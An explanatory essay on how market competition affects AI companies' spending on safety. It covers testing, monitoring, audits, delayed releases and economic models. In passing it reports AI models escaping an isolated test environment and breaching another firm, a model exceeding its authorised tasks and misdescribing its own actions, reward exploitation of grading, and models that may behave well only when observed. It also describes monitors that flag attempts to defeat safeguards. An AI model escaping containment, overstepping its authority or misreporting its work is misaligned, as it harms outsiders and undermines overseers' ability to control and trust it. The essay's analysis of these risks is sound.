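# Whether market competition constrains or encourages spending on AI ethics and safety

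## What firms buy with ethics and safety spending, and what counts as too much

Competition can push companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems to spend either less or more on making those systems less harmful. A company that tests a new model for an extra month gives its rivals a month to sell theirs, but if it skips the tests, it may lose customers once the model starts deleting their files. Executives, economists and AI safety researchers disagree about which effect is stronger, and about whether the outcome benefits anyone besides the companies and their customers.

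Ethics and safety spending includes money, staff and computing power, as well as delays and any usefulness a firm gives up to make its AI less harmful or better behaved. Much of it never appears in a budget. If a company makes its chatbot decline certain requests, the main cost may be losing customers who go elsewhere for an answer.

### Seven kinds of spending

Testing before release is the most familiar kind of safety spending. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched a model called GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's safety overview for the model, its staff and outside testers had first tried to jailbreak it, which means finding wordings that trick a model into doing what its developers trained it to refuse. The company also ran an alignment evaluation, which checks whether the model acts as people intend, and did not let its employees use Astra until the evaluation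 was complete.

Safety training changes the model itself. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described using alignment techniques at more stages of training than before to make its models more honest about what they have done and less likely to exploit flaws in how their work is graded.

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached another AI company, Hugging Face, according to CBS News in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring, which means watching models while they work. The new system runs small detectors on a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and passes anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which search the model's actions and reasoning for data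 theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. OpenAI put the overhead at roughly a fifth of the computing power that the watched models use.

Restricting how a model can be used reduces what a firm can offer most customers. Axios (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI kept Astra's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI did so, according to the article, because it judged that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance.

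Outside audits require a firm to share access and accept exposure more than to spend money. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, office space, company hardware and roughly the internal access that its own risk teams have. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic's rival OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors the following month. ITPro noted in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that OpenAI tied the agreements to a commitment it had made to the White House, so its audience included the government as well as customers.

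A delayed release costs sales. OpenAI planned to release a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. In tests the model had gone beyond its authorised tasks and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Delays can also begin during training. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August. Anthropic insisted that its own measures were strong enough for it to continue, and *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) noted that the two firms' release schedules might diverge. A delay puts a lot of revenue at risk when customers want the newest model. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months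 old, according to *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* (Yeni Şafak).

Finally, a firm can turn down business. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its tools in certain offensive operations, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Greek outlet Newsbeast, citing Politico, in *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. The president also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that it might lose material revenue as a result, Reuters reported in *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

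Such choices may not be pure sacrifice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited the company's clash with the Pentagon, its aggressive filtering of biology requests and its refusal to sell to companies based in China as proof that it is serious. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these choices came at substantial cost, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the company to make them.

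### Who notices

Buyers notice training that makes a model honest and keeps it within its instructions, because they suffer when that training fails. A software firm that gives a job to an AI agent (a model that carries out many steps on its own) needs to know what the agent accessed or changed, and GPT-6.1 Astra could not reliably report this.

Restrictions and delays are just as visible to buyers, but buyers see only the drawbacks. A security researcher outside OpenAI's trusted group gets a weaker tool, while the benefit goes to, say, a hospital that never learns it would otherwise have been hacked. Customers don't notice the monitoring of models in training, or the isolation of the computers used to train them, unless these measures raise the price or slow the next release. The measures mostly protect outsiders. The breach of Hugging Face, for example, happened during a test, before anyone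 had bought anything. Declining a military contract likewise protects people whom an operation might harm, but doesn't improve the product for other customers.

Jailbreak resistance benefits both the businesses that buy a model and people outside the sale. A shop that puts a chatbot on its website does not want strangers talking it into insults or absurd discounts, so the shop has its own reason to value a robust model. But a fraudster can also use a jailbroken model to cheat someone who has no dealings with the shop or the model's maker.

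Audits give buyers information but don't directly protect anyone. Buyers otherwise know little about a model's safety testing, because nobody can tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one by chatting with it. An audit's value to them depends on the auditor's independence, and Reuters reported that experts were concerned about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers.

### Externalities, trade-offs and rivals

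An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a sale. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI that produces intimate images of people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that no price reflects. According to the report, firms have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

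Safety measures can also make a product less useful to buyers. The safety-performance trade-off, sometimes called the alignment tax, is the usefulness, speed or money that a firm gives up for extra safety. Rai quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying of GPT-6.1 Astra, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." According to CBS News, a model that keeps strictly within its authority may give up when it meets an obstacle, which Jain called laziness. CBS also reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessors but fell short on staying in bounds. Buyers want an agent that persists but also asks permission. Anthropic told investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that accept no such limits, Yeni Şafak reported.

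How much that matters depends on the intensity of competition, or how readily customers move to a rival when one firm's product gets worse or more expensive. Much evidence suggests they could switch easily in 2026. Prices for AI text processing had fallen 97 per cent since the end of 2024, and open-weight models, whose parameters are public so anyone can run and alter them, trailed the best closed models by only about four months. According to *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, and many of its largest customers had no long contract.

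Yeni Şafak reported that open models' share of text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, rose from 13 per cent in April 2026 to more than half in August, yet Anthropic still collected nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Customers seem to have moved a great deal of cheap work to open models while still paying a premium for the rest. So competition was intense for some uses and noticeably weaker for others.

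### Three meanings of "too much"

Whether a firm spends too much on safety depends on whose losses one counts. In an invented example with made-up numbers, an AI product can have safety level 0, 1, 2 or 3. A higher level raises the price and makes the product less useful to the buyer, but it reduces the expected losses for the buyer and third parties (each possible loss multiplied by its probability).

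| Safety level | Buyer's cost in price and lost usefulness | Buyer's expected losses | Buyer's total | Third parties' expected losses | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 29 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 7 | 23 |
| 3 | 18 | 5 | 23 | 3 | 26 |

The buyer's total is lowest at level 1, the buyers' optimum, which serves the product's users best if harm to others is ignored. Society's total, which counts harm to everyone, is lowest at level 2, the social optimum. Moving from level 1 to level 2 costs the buyer 6 and saves the buyer only 4, so a self-interested buyer does not want it. It also saves third parties 8, so society as a whole benefits.

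Suppose a rival offers level 1. Customers save 6 by switching from a firm at level 0 and 9 by switching from a firm at level 3, so both firms lose business until they match the rival. Competition therefore raises safety in the first case and lowers it in the second, and in both the market settles below the social optimum. The firm at level 3 was overspending by its customers' standard and by society's, but society's total cost still rises from 26 to 29 when competition moves the firm to level 1.

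All this assumes that customers move for any saving, however small. Suppose instead that they face a switching cost of 3 in time and trouble. Customers still abandon levels 0 and 3, but a customer at level 2 would gain only 2 by leaving, so stays. A firm whose owners want level 2 can then offer it and survive. If the switching cost is 7, however, the careless firm at level 0 keeps its customers too. Weak competition therefore lets owners choose either care or neglect. At Anthropic, the founders collectively control a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so their wishes will count for a good deal.

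A third benchmark is the industry-profit optimum, the level of safety that would maximise the combined profit of all the firms in the market. It can differ from what buyers want because AI companies share a reputation. According to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, from Boston 25 News, Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving anyone's advanced AI could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and sweeping regulation, even if its own models had not caused the incident.

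The invented example can show this with two more assumptions. The first is that every extra 1 in the buyer's total takes 1 from the industry's combined profit, because buyers will pay that much less. The second is that some fraction of third parties' losses comes back to the industry as lawsuits, new rules and lost trust. If that fraction is a tenth, the industry's total cost is 15.5 at level 1 and 16.7 at level 2, so the firms together do best at level 1. If it is a half, the costs are 21.5 and 19.5, so they do best at level 2. The best level changes from 1 to 2 when the fraction passes a quarter.

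Above a quarter, all the firms would gain from moving to level 2 together, but none would want to go first while customers switch freely. A firm that moved alone would lose its customers to rivals at level 1, and those rivals would get most of the benefit to the industry's reputation. thezvi reads Anthropic's position on slowing the most advanced AI development in much the same way, as a willingness to slow down with the rest of the industry but not alone.

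Liability would be a simpler way to change the calculation. If firms had to pay for third parties' losses and added them to the price, the buyer's total cost would equal society's, and buyers would choose level 2 even if they cared nothing for strangers. But liability is difficult to apply because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, AI harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and responsibility is spread over developers, application builders and users.

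No real firm has a table like this one. Dagens PS reported that Anthropic calls its safety work resource-intensive and the return on it unclear. But the benchmarks still help sort out complaints. A user who finds Astra's limits on hacking excessive and an official who finds them too lax could both be right, if the limits are stricter than the buyers' optimum but looser than the social optimum.

There are four competing views of what happens in practice. The first is that AI companies need people to adopt their products, so a firm that adds many restrictions, like the one at level 3, loses users until it loosens them. The second is that buyers want AI they can trust, so competition rewards firms for becoming safer and punishes those at level 0. The third, held by pessimists, some of whom use formal models of races, is that each firm cuts safety because its rivals may, which leaves the market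 with less safety than society needs. The fourth is that the strength of competition matters less than what owners and buyers already want.

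## The case that the need for adoption limits spending on ethics and safety

The argument that the need for adoption limits spending on ethics and safety starts from the fact that an AI company earns nothing from a model nobody uses, however safe it is. Restrictions, delays and higher prices make a product less attractive, and users who dislike them can go to a rival. A firm that loses its users also loses the income that pays for its research, including safety research, so the market limits what any one firm can spend. Different writers have defended these steps separately, but nobody seems to have set out the whole argument, and some of these writers would reject its conclusion.

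### From invention to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguish four things that people often lump together as AI progress. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, that make AI better at various tasks. Innovation is the development of products that people and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption grows. Diffusion sometimes requires new laws and social norms, or changes in how firms organise their work.

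In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives a language model as an example of an invention, a code editor built on it as an innovation, and people who use the editor to make simple apps as early adopters.

An AI company pays for invention and innovation but earns its money from adoption. A product put online is available to everyone at once, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people still need time to change how they work and to learn to avoid the risks. Electricity, for example, had barely raised measured productivity nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once factory owners rearranged their buildings around production lines.

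AI use in late 2026 was also well behind what the models could do. The US Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). The latest national share of businesses using AI is just under a quarter, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page covers use by individual workers, based on a random sample of US employees. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) covers profits, based on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people.

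| Measure | Share | Period in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in any business function | 24.6% | 21 September to 4 October | Kent Applied |
| The same, for firms with 250 or more employees | 40.7% | Average of six surveys to October | Willison |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | August | Gallup |
| US employees who use it at least a few times a week | 32% | August | Gallup |
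| US employees who use it daily | 16% | August | Gallup |
| Respondents who credit AI with any effect on their organisation's operating profit | 37% | May to June | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Respondents who credit it with at least 5% of that profit and call its value significant | 6% | May to June | Tinkoff and colleagues |

Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend a lot on the question asked. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, more than twice the Census share. Some firms probably pay for tools they seldom use, and the two samples may differ. Counting firms also understates how many people work where AI is used, because large firms use it more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in the winter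 of 2025–26, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

Business use of AI is growing. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used survey results released in November 2025 to put the employment-weighted share using AI at only 11 per cent, and warned of implications for trillions of dollars of spending. That figure came from an older question that covered only AI used in producing goods or services. The Census Bureau broadened the wording in November 2025 to cover any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). On the new wording, the share rose from 17.3 per cent that month to 24.6 per cent eleven months later. This was slightly more than firms had forecast. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share expecting to use AI within six months at 20 to 23 per cent.

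Even so, at about the time OpenAI was restricting Astra's hacking abilities, about two-thirds of US employees used AI less than a few times a week, if at all. Nor does use guarantee profit. Eight in ten of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but the share reporting any effect on profit hadn't changed in a year.

### How restrictions could cost a firm its income

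The economists Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, credit Hendrycks (2023) with a reason why restricted AI might lose to unrestricted AI. An unrestricted system can behave responsibly whenever that is profitable, and it can also do profitable things that a restricted system cannot do.

Requiring human review can make an AI product less competitive. If a product processes 1,000 invoices a day and a person needs two minutes to approve each one, review takes more than 33 hours of work a day. A rival product that asks for approval of only the 30 most unusual invoices needs one hour. Narayanan and Kapoor think that when a person must approve every decision, either the reviewer approves decisions without properly checking them or the product is "outcompeted by a less safe solution".

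Firms may also limit safety spending because it can delay products and raise prices. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against firms that put speed first. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs were already limiting their organisation's use of AI, so a safety measure that raises the price would presumably cut use further. Regulation might slow adoption too. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), audits and fines raise safety but reduce the profits from adopting AI.

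Users who dislike a provider's restrictions can switch to another provider or to an open-weight model. Ao and Wu list some differences between providers. OpenAI and Anthropic both combine fixed rules with behaviour that businesses and users can adjust. Google lets developers choose how strictly to filter harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, but always blocks certain core harms. xAI puts more weight on user control, within legal and safety limits.

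Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, wrote in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that as competitive pressure rises, some competitors drop out because they can't keep up. Owners who accept lower profits can stay in business longer, but only while the firm breaks even. If the firm that drops out spent more on safety than its rivals, that spending ends and its customers move to firms that spend less.

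This argument holds only if enough users actually leave and if safety work makes the service noticeably worse for them. How much worse depends partly on computing power, because a chip can't run safety experiments and answer customers' questions at the same time.

### What safety research might cost customers

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify this by modelling one leading AI lab. The lab initially devotes 50 per cent of its computing power to capabilities research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to serving customers. Over 18 months it goes from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, and during that time humanity might permanently lose control of the AI.

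Gan's model assumes a 75 per cent chance of that catastrophe without extra safety work. Gan took the number from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and presents it as a scenario rather than an estimate. Gan also runs the model with a 25 per cent chance.

Safety research builds up knowledge, and each addition reduces all later danger by the same proportion. But extra computing power for safety has diminishing returns. Half of the learning at the starting share of 5 per cent of computing power would happen even without any dedicated computing power, for example because the lab studies models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share, so doubling the share to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

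The value customers get also varies with the square root of their share of computing power. If that share falls from 45 to 35.2 per cent, a 22 per cent cut, they lose only 11.5 per cent of the value, because the square root of 35.2/45 is about 0.885. Moving the freed computing power to safety raises safety's share to 14.8 per cent and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent.

The lab does better if it spends most of the extra computing power early, when it protects against more of the danger still to come. This timing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent in the milder scenario, for the same total loss to customers. Gan describes that loss as about 2.1 months of the average service that customers would have received over the 18 months. Further cuts in service reduce the risk by less. Tripling the loss of service value to 34.5 per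 cent lowers the chance of catastrophe to 36 per cent, and doubling the loss again lowers the chance only to 30 per cent.

The performance loss here comes from customers having less computing power to serve them, which in practice might mean slower answers or tighter usage limits. The model itself is no worse, and every new capability arrives on the same date as before. The loss also varies over time. In one of the simpler front-loaded plans, customers receive 24.2 per cent of computing power instead of 45 per cent until the lab is three-tenths of the way up the capability scale, which takes about 12 of the 18 months by Gan's equations.

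Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so customers would be back to their original amount after about five and a half months. But a rival with the same amount of computing power that still gave customers 45 per cent of it would be offering them nearly twice as much. Many customers would switch, which Gan's model doesn't allow. The model has only one lab, a regulator enforces how that lab divides its computing power, and rivals appear only as a deadline the lab must meet. It measures services on an index and includes neither prices nor profits. So a regulator who accepted Gan's assumptions could gain a lot of safety for a modest loss of service, but a single firm trying the same thing might lose far more than 11.5 per cent of its business.

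The gain in safety depends on generous assumptions. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, and acknowledges that this choice makes the research productive. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. In a variant where it continues, spending the same 11.5 per cent at a constant rate leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent. The result also depends on how much customers mind losing computing power. If the value they get were proportional to their computing power, an 11.5 per cent loss spread evenly over the period would reduce the risk only to 65 per cent, instead of 58.

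The computing power could come from capability research instead of customers. Gan calculates that each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the 18-month period by 0.11 months, or about three days. Taking it from research is better when capability research uses more than about 64 per cent of the total. Anthropic's accounts suggest that it might, since paying customers received at most 27 per cent of the company's spending on computing in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73 per cent or more also covers free users and internal use, so the research share could be lower than that. Gan concludes that, on those accounts, computing power for extra safety work should come from capability research rather than from further rationing of customers. Customers would then keep their present service and wait longer for better models.

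### Whether firms are near the limit

Even if the adoption argument is right, it shows only that a limit exists. Customers would abandon a chatbot that refused every request, but that doesn't show whether today's chatbots refuse too much.

Some evidence suggests that leading firms can bear the costs of safety measures. Gan reports Anthropic's statement that demand for its computing power has historically exceeded what it could supply, even though it has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models for safety reasons. A firm in this position that loses customers over a restriction can sell the same computing power to others. It can't recover the cost of safety research in this way, because it can't sell the chips it uses for that research. But this cost was small at Anthropic, which estimated from rough labels that safety took about 6 per cent of its research computing power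 in one week of 2026. OpenAI could also afford its expanded monitoring.

The slow spread of AI is usually a reason to worry about losing users, but it also weakens the case against delaying new models. Tara Balakrishnan, who co-wrote the McKinsey report, writes that the limiting factor is increasingly an organisation's ability to absorb change. If so, most firms would hardly notice a new model coming out a month late. Heavy users would notice, and they matter more to an AI company's income. Anthropic, for example, earns most of its revenue from its newest models and a large part of it from a few big customers. So how long a company can delay probably depends on a fairly small group of demanding buyers.

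The need to win customers may also hold safety spending below the social optimum, as in the earlier invented example. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that give computing capacity to an AI agent, which divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task. The owner loses income whenever the agent diverts capacity, and so has a reason to want a better-behaved agent. But if the diversion also harms other firms, as when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, investors may not take all the costs into account.

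Dafoe suggests using the word "safety" only for work to make AI safer that does not contribute to performance. The argument that the need for adoption limits safety spending is then almost true by definition, since anything buyers want counts as performance and competition limits the rest. The argument claims much more if "safety" includes everything a firm does to make its AI safer, because some of that work attracts users.

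### When safety brings users in

Restrictions can make a product more useful by changing how other people treat its user. Ao and Wu model people who send AI agents to deal with strangers. Both sides gain if they cooperate, but each gains more by cheating a cooperative partner. Some people are selfish and others prefer to cooperate if the other side does, but nobody can tell which type a stranger is. Each person chooses either a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, or an unrestricted one, and the other side can see the choice.

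Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person gets 5 points for cheating a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual cheating and 0 for cooperating with a cheat. Cooperative people also get satisfaction worth 3 points from mutual cooperation, so it is worth 6 to them. Without AI, they cooperate only if at least half the population is cooperative. With a moral AI, they can prove their intentions to every cooperative person they meet, so they get 6 points from each cooperative person and 0 from each selfish one. On average, this beats the certain 1 point from mutual cheating if more than one person in six is cooperative.

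The product's success then undermines it, because selfish people cheat the users of moral AI and earn more than they do. Ao and Wu assume that the types who earn more become more common, so cooperative people dwindle until nobody wants the moral AI. An AI company planning for the next few years can probably ignore this decline, because it depends on a change in the mix of human characters. The decline also need not happen if people can refuse to deal with unrestricted AIs. The early part of the model, in which customers choose an AI because it is visibly restricted, is more relevant to such a company.

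Safety might also raise use by reducing distrust. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning that make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still rely on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. They name safety as a major reason. One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in testing it could use diagnoses that doctors had already made. Better testing would have delayed the tool but might have led to a useful one.

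Survey results differ on how common such distrust is. *AI adoption insights* (Leaver, 2026) reports on a monthly Australian government survey of at least 400 small and medium-sized businesses. Between December 2025 and February 2026, about 65 per cent of the businesses not adopting AI said they distrusted its decisions or strongly preferred to keep human control, 54 per cent said AI wasn't relevant to them, and 19 per cent said they didn't know how to use it.

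The North Carolina Department of Commerce reports that 63 per cent of the state's businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months said it didn't apply to their work, while about 22 per cent cited privacy or security concerns and only about 7 per cent cited cost. Part of the difference from the Australian result may come from the questions, since the Australian figure combines distrust with a wish for control that even a very reliable AI might not satisfy.

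Workers also give mixed reasons for not using AI. Among US employees who have AI tools at work and don't use them, 46 per cent prefer to keep working as they do now, according to Fortune (2026), citing Gallup. About four in ten said they were ethically opposed to AI, were worried about data privacy or doubted it would help. Jones (2026), in *Why your employees aren't using AI*, writes that nearly half of workers who don't use AI have ethical objections or concerns about privacy and security. Fortune also spoke to a lawyer who had found that AI research tools, even those built for legal work, made up information.

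More safety spending would help with some of these objections. A law firm might adopt a tool that stopped inventing cases, and a company worried about its data might accept one with better privacy protection. But a builder who sees no use for AI won't buy a safer version of it, and someone who opposes the technology on principle may not either. Measures that holdouts never see, such as isolating the computers that train a model, wouldn't reassure most of them, so the adoption argument still mostly holds for this kind of spending.

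Firms that already do well with AI seem to take more care with it. The 6 per cent of McKinsey's respondents who reported large profits from AI were much more likely than others to say that their organisations were working to prevent unauthorised actions by AI and the exploitation of technical vulnerabilities. That group has only 92 people, and Tinkoff and colleagues found that its members also use AI in more parts of their businesses, so they may take more precautions because more can go wrong.

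## The case that competition rewards safer AI products

People who think competition rewards safety argue that customers avoid AI that embarrasses, misleads or endangers them, so careless companies lose sales to careful ones. If they are right, much of the safety spending that looks like a sacrifice is an ordinary business expense. Economic models support part of this argument, mainly for companies that pay for their own accidents.

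### How an unsafe product loses money

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made this case soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe*, Belfield (2023) points out that a company can't earn money from a model it has had to take down. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after launch because it had made racist and inflammatory statements. In 2022, Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days, when it had confidently cited academic papers that didn't exist. ChatGPT, by contrast, grew to more than 100 million users without OpenAI having to withdraw it or change it much.

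A failure can hurt a company even if the product stays online. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist and then threatened them. Microsoft responded by limiting the number of messages in a conversation, and the chatbot stopped answering questions about itself. Bing's users got a more restricted product because Microsoft had done too little beforehand.

Belfield's main example of success is GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety*, the company spent more than six months making the model safer after it finished training. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content and 40 per cent more likely to give factual answers. Almost any buyer wants factual answers, but refusing disallowed requests mostly protects other people and OpenAI's reputation. Belfield acknowledges that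 training a model to refuse such requests sometimes makes it refuse too much.

It is hard to say how much of ChatGPT's success came from safety. TIME notes that GPT-3, an earlier model that was probably about as large as ChatGPT, never attracted nearly as many users, and that the biggest change was extensive training on human feedback. Much of that training filtered out offensive and harmful output, but it also made the model more useful. People who preferred ChatGPT got both improvements at once, along with a convenient chat window.

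Tay, Galactica and Bing all failed in public within days or weeks and embarrassed the companies that released them. Competition does less to discourage harm to people who don't use the product. Belfield also criticises Meta for releasing the parameters of its LLaMA model. They soon reached the internet forum 4chan, where Belfield expected people to use the model to produce disinformation and hate. Whatever harm followed, buyers have not avoided open-weight models, whose share of traffic on Vercel has grown.

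Customers can also reward only the safety they can see. A company has a strong commercial reason to stop its model from insulting people, but a weaker one to find out whether the model behaves well only when it seems to be observed, because customers cannot distinguish this from consistently good behaviour. Training that removed the visible symptoms would satisfy customers, at least until the model became capable enough for the difference to matter.

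### Trust as a selling point

Anthropic has staked more on this argument than any other large AI company. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said that "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. The same article says that more than 300,000 startups, developers and companies use Anthropic's Claude model. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* credits the company's emphasis on safety with helping it win over big business. But a company might choose Claude because it writes good code and care little about safety. Separating these reasons would require measuring what buyers would pay for safety alone.

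According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*, Dario Amodei hopes that Anthropic's way of competing will start a "race to the top", in which other companies have to match its safety practices. This could work even if customers cared only a little about safety, as long as the practices were cheap for rivals to copy. It would work less well for expensive practices. Amodei has admitted that balancing safety against commercial pressure is difficult, according to Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026).

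Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, thinks the whole AI industry needs safety to grow. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he notes that passengers boarded planes an estimated five billion times in a year, mostly without a second thought, because decades of work had made flying safe. Cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry, similarly makes people willing to do business online. Ralston runs a fund that invests in AI safety startups, so he has a financial interest in the argument.

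In both examples, the buyer is among those at risk. A plane crash kills the airline's own customers, and a company that buys cybersecurity is protecting itself. A hospital harmed by someone else's AI isn't the AI company's customer, so it can't respond by withholding its business. Ralston concedes that markets are unlikely to solve the gravest dangers, such as misaligned systems that threaten human existence, and calls for public investment and international cooperation to address them.

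Ralston's startups sell safety separately from the AI itself. One of them, the AI Underwriting Company, is developing insurance standards for AI agents. If insurers charged more to cover badly behaved agents, buyers could compare the risk of accidents by comparing premiums, and companies with safer agents would have lower costs.

According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the AI risk campaign group Future of Life Institute, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the main obstacle to wider adoption is that people don't trust AI systems. Surveys of businesses that don't use AI give this only mixed support, since many of those businesses see no use for it. Aguirre's remedy would not please the largest AI companies. He wants developers to build and test tools for particular purposes, such as scientific research or keeping a calendar, instead of one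 system meant to do everything.

### Why competing deployers pay for safety

If accidents cost a firm money, it can have a reason to invest in safety even when its customers never think about it. Nikita Tsoy of INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, models this in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One company, the provider, builds a general AI model, and several others, the deployers, put it into competing products. In Tsoy's example, the deployers are travel agencies whose chatbots answer customers' questions. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a penalty.

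The provider first decides how much safety training to do, measured by the number of training examples. Each deployer then negotiates a fee for access to the model. Next, the deployers decide how much safety training to add using their own data. Finally, they decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy it all. At each stage, everyone anticipates what will happen later.

A deployer's cost per unit sold is a + b/n^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b scales the extra cost from accidents when training is incomplete, n is the amount of safety data, and β determines how quickly more data reduces that extra cost. If β is a half, four times as much data halves the extra cost. The provider's examples count for less than the deployer's own because they are less relevant to the deployer's task. Under one plausible setting, 10,000 of the provider's examples have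 the same effect as 100 of the deployer's.

Suppose there are two deployers and M customers. The deployers' products score 0.5 on a scale of substitutability that runs from 0, for products that don't compete, to 1, for products that customers consider identical. The price of each product is therefore 1 minus the deployer's own output per customer and minus half its rival's. Each unit costs 0.5 to supply, including the cost of accidents, and access to the AI model is free.

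Each deployer then sells 0.2 units per customer at a price of 0.7. It earns 0.2 on each unit, so its profit is 0.2 × 0.2 × M, or 0.04M. At the most profitable output, the margin on each unit always equals the output per customer, so profit in this model is M times the square of output per customer.

Suppose safety training cuts one deployer's unit cost from 0.5 to 0.4. Before the cost of training, its output rises to about 0.253 and its profit rises by 0.024M to about 0.064M. The rival now faces a lower-cost competitor, so its output falls to about 0.187 and it loses 0.005M. The two firms' combined profit rises by only 0.019M. If the training costs 0.022M, the deployer still gains, but the firms' combined profit falls.

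The rival can do the same training. The table shows what a deployer earns after paying for any training it does.

| | Rival does not train | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer does not train | 0.0400M | 0.0348M |
| Deployer trains | 0.0422M | 0.0356M |

Each deployer earns more by training, whatever its rival does, so both train, and both end up with less than the 0.04M they would have earned if neither had. Customers gain about 0.026M because the price falls from 0.70 to 0.64, and that gain is three times what the two deployers lose. Models of a race to the bottom have a similar structure, but in those a firm takes business from its rivals by cutting safety. Here a firm does so by improving safety, because an unsafe firm has to pay for its own accidents.

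### More than the industry wants, but not always more

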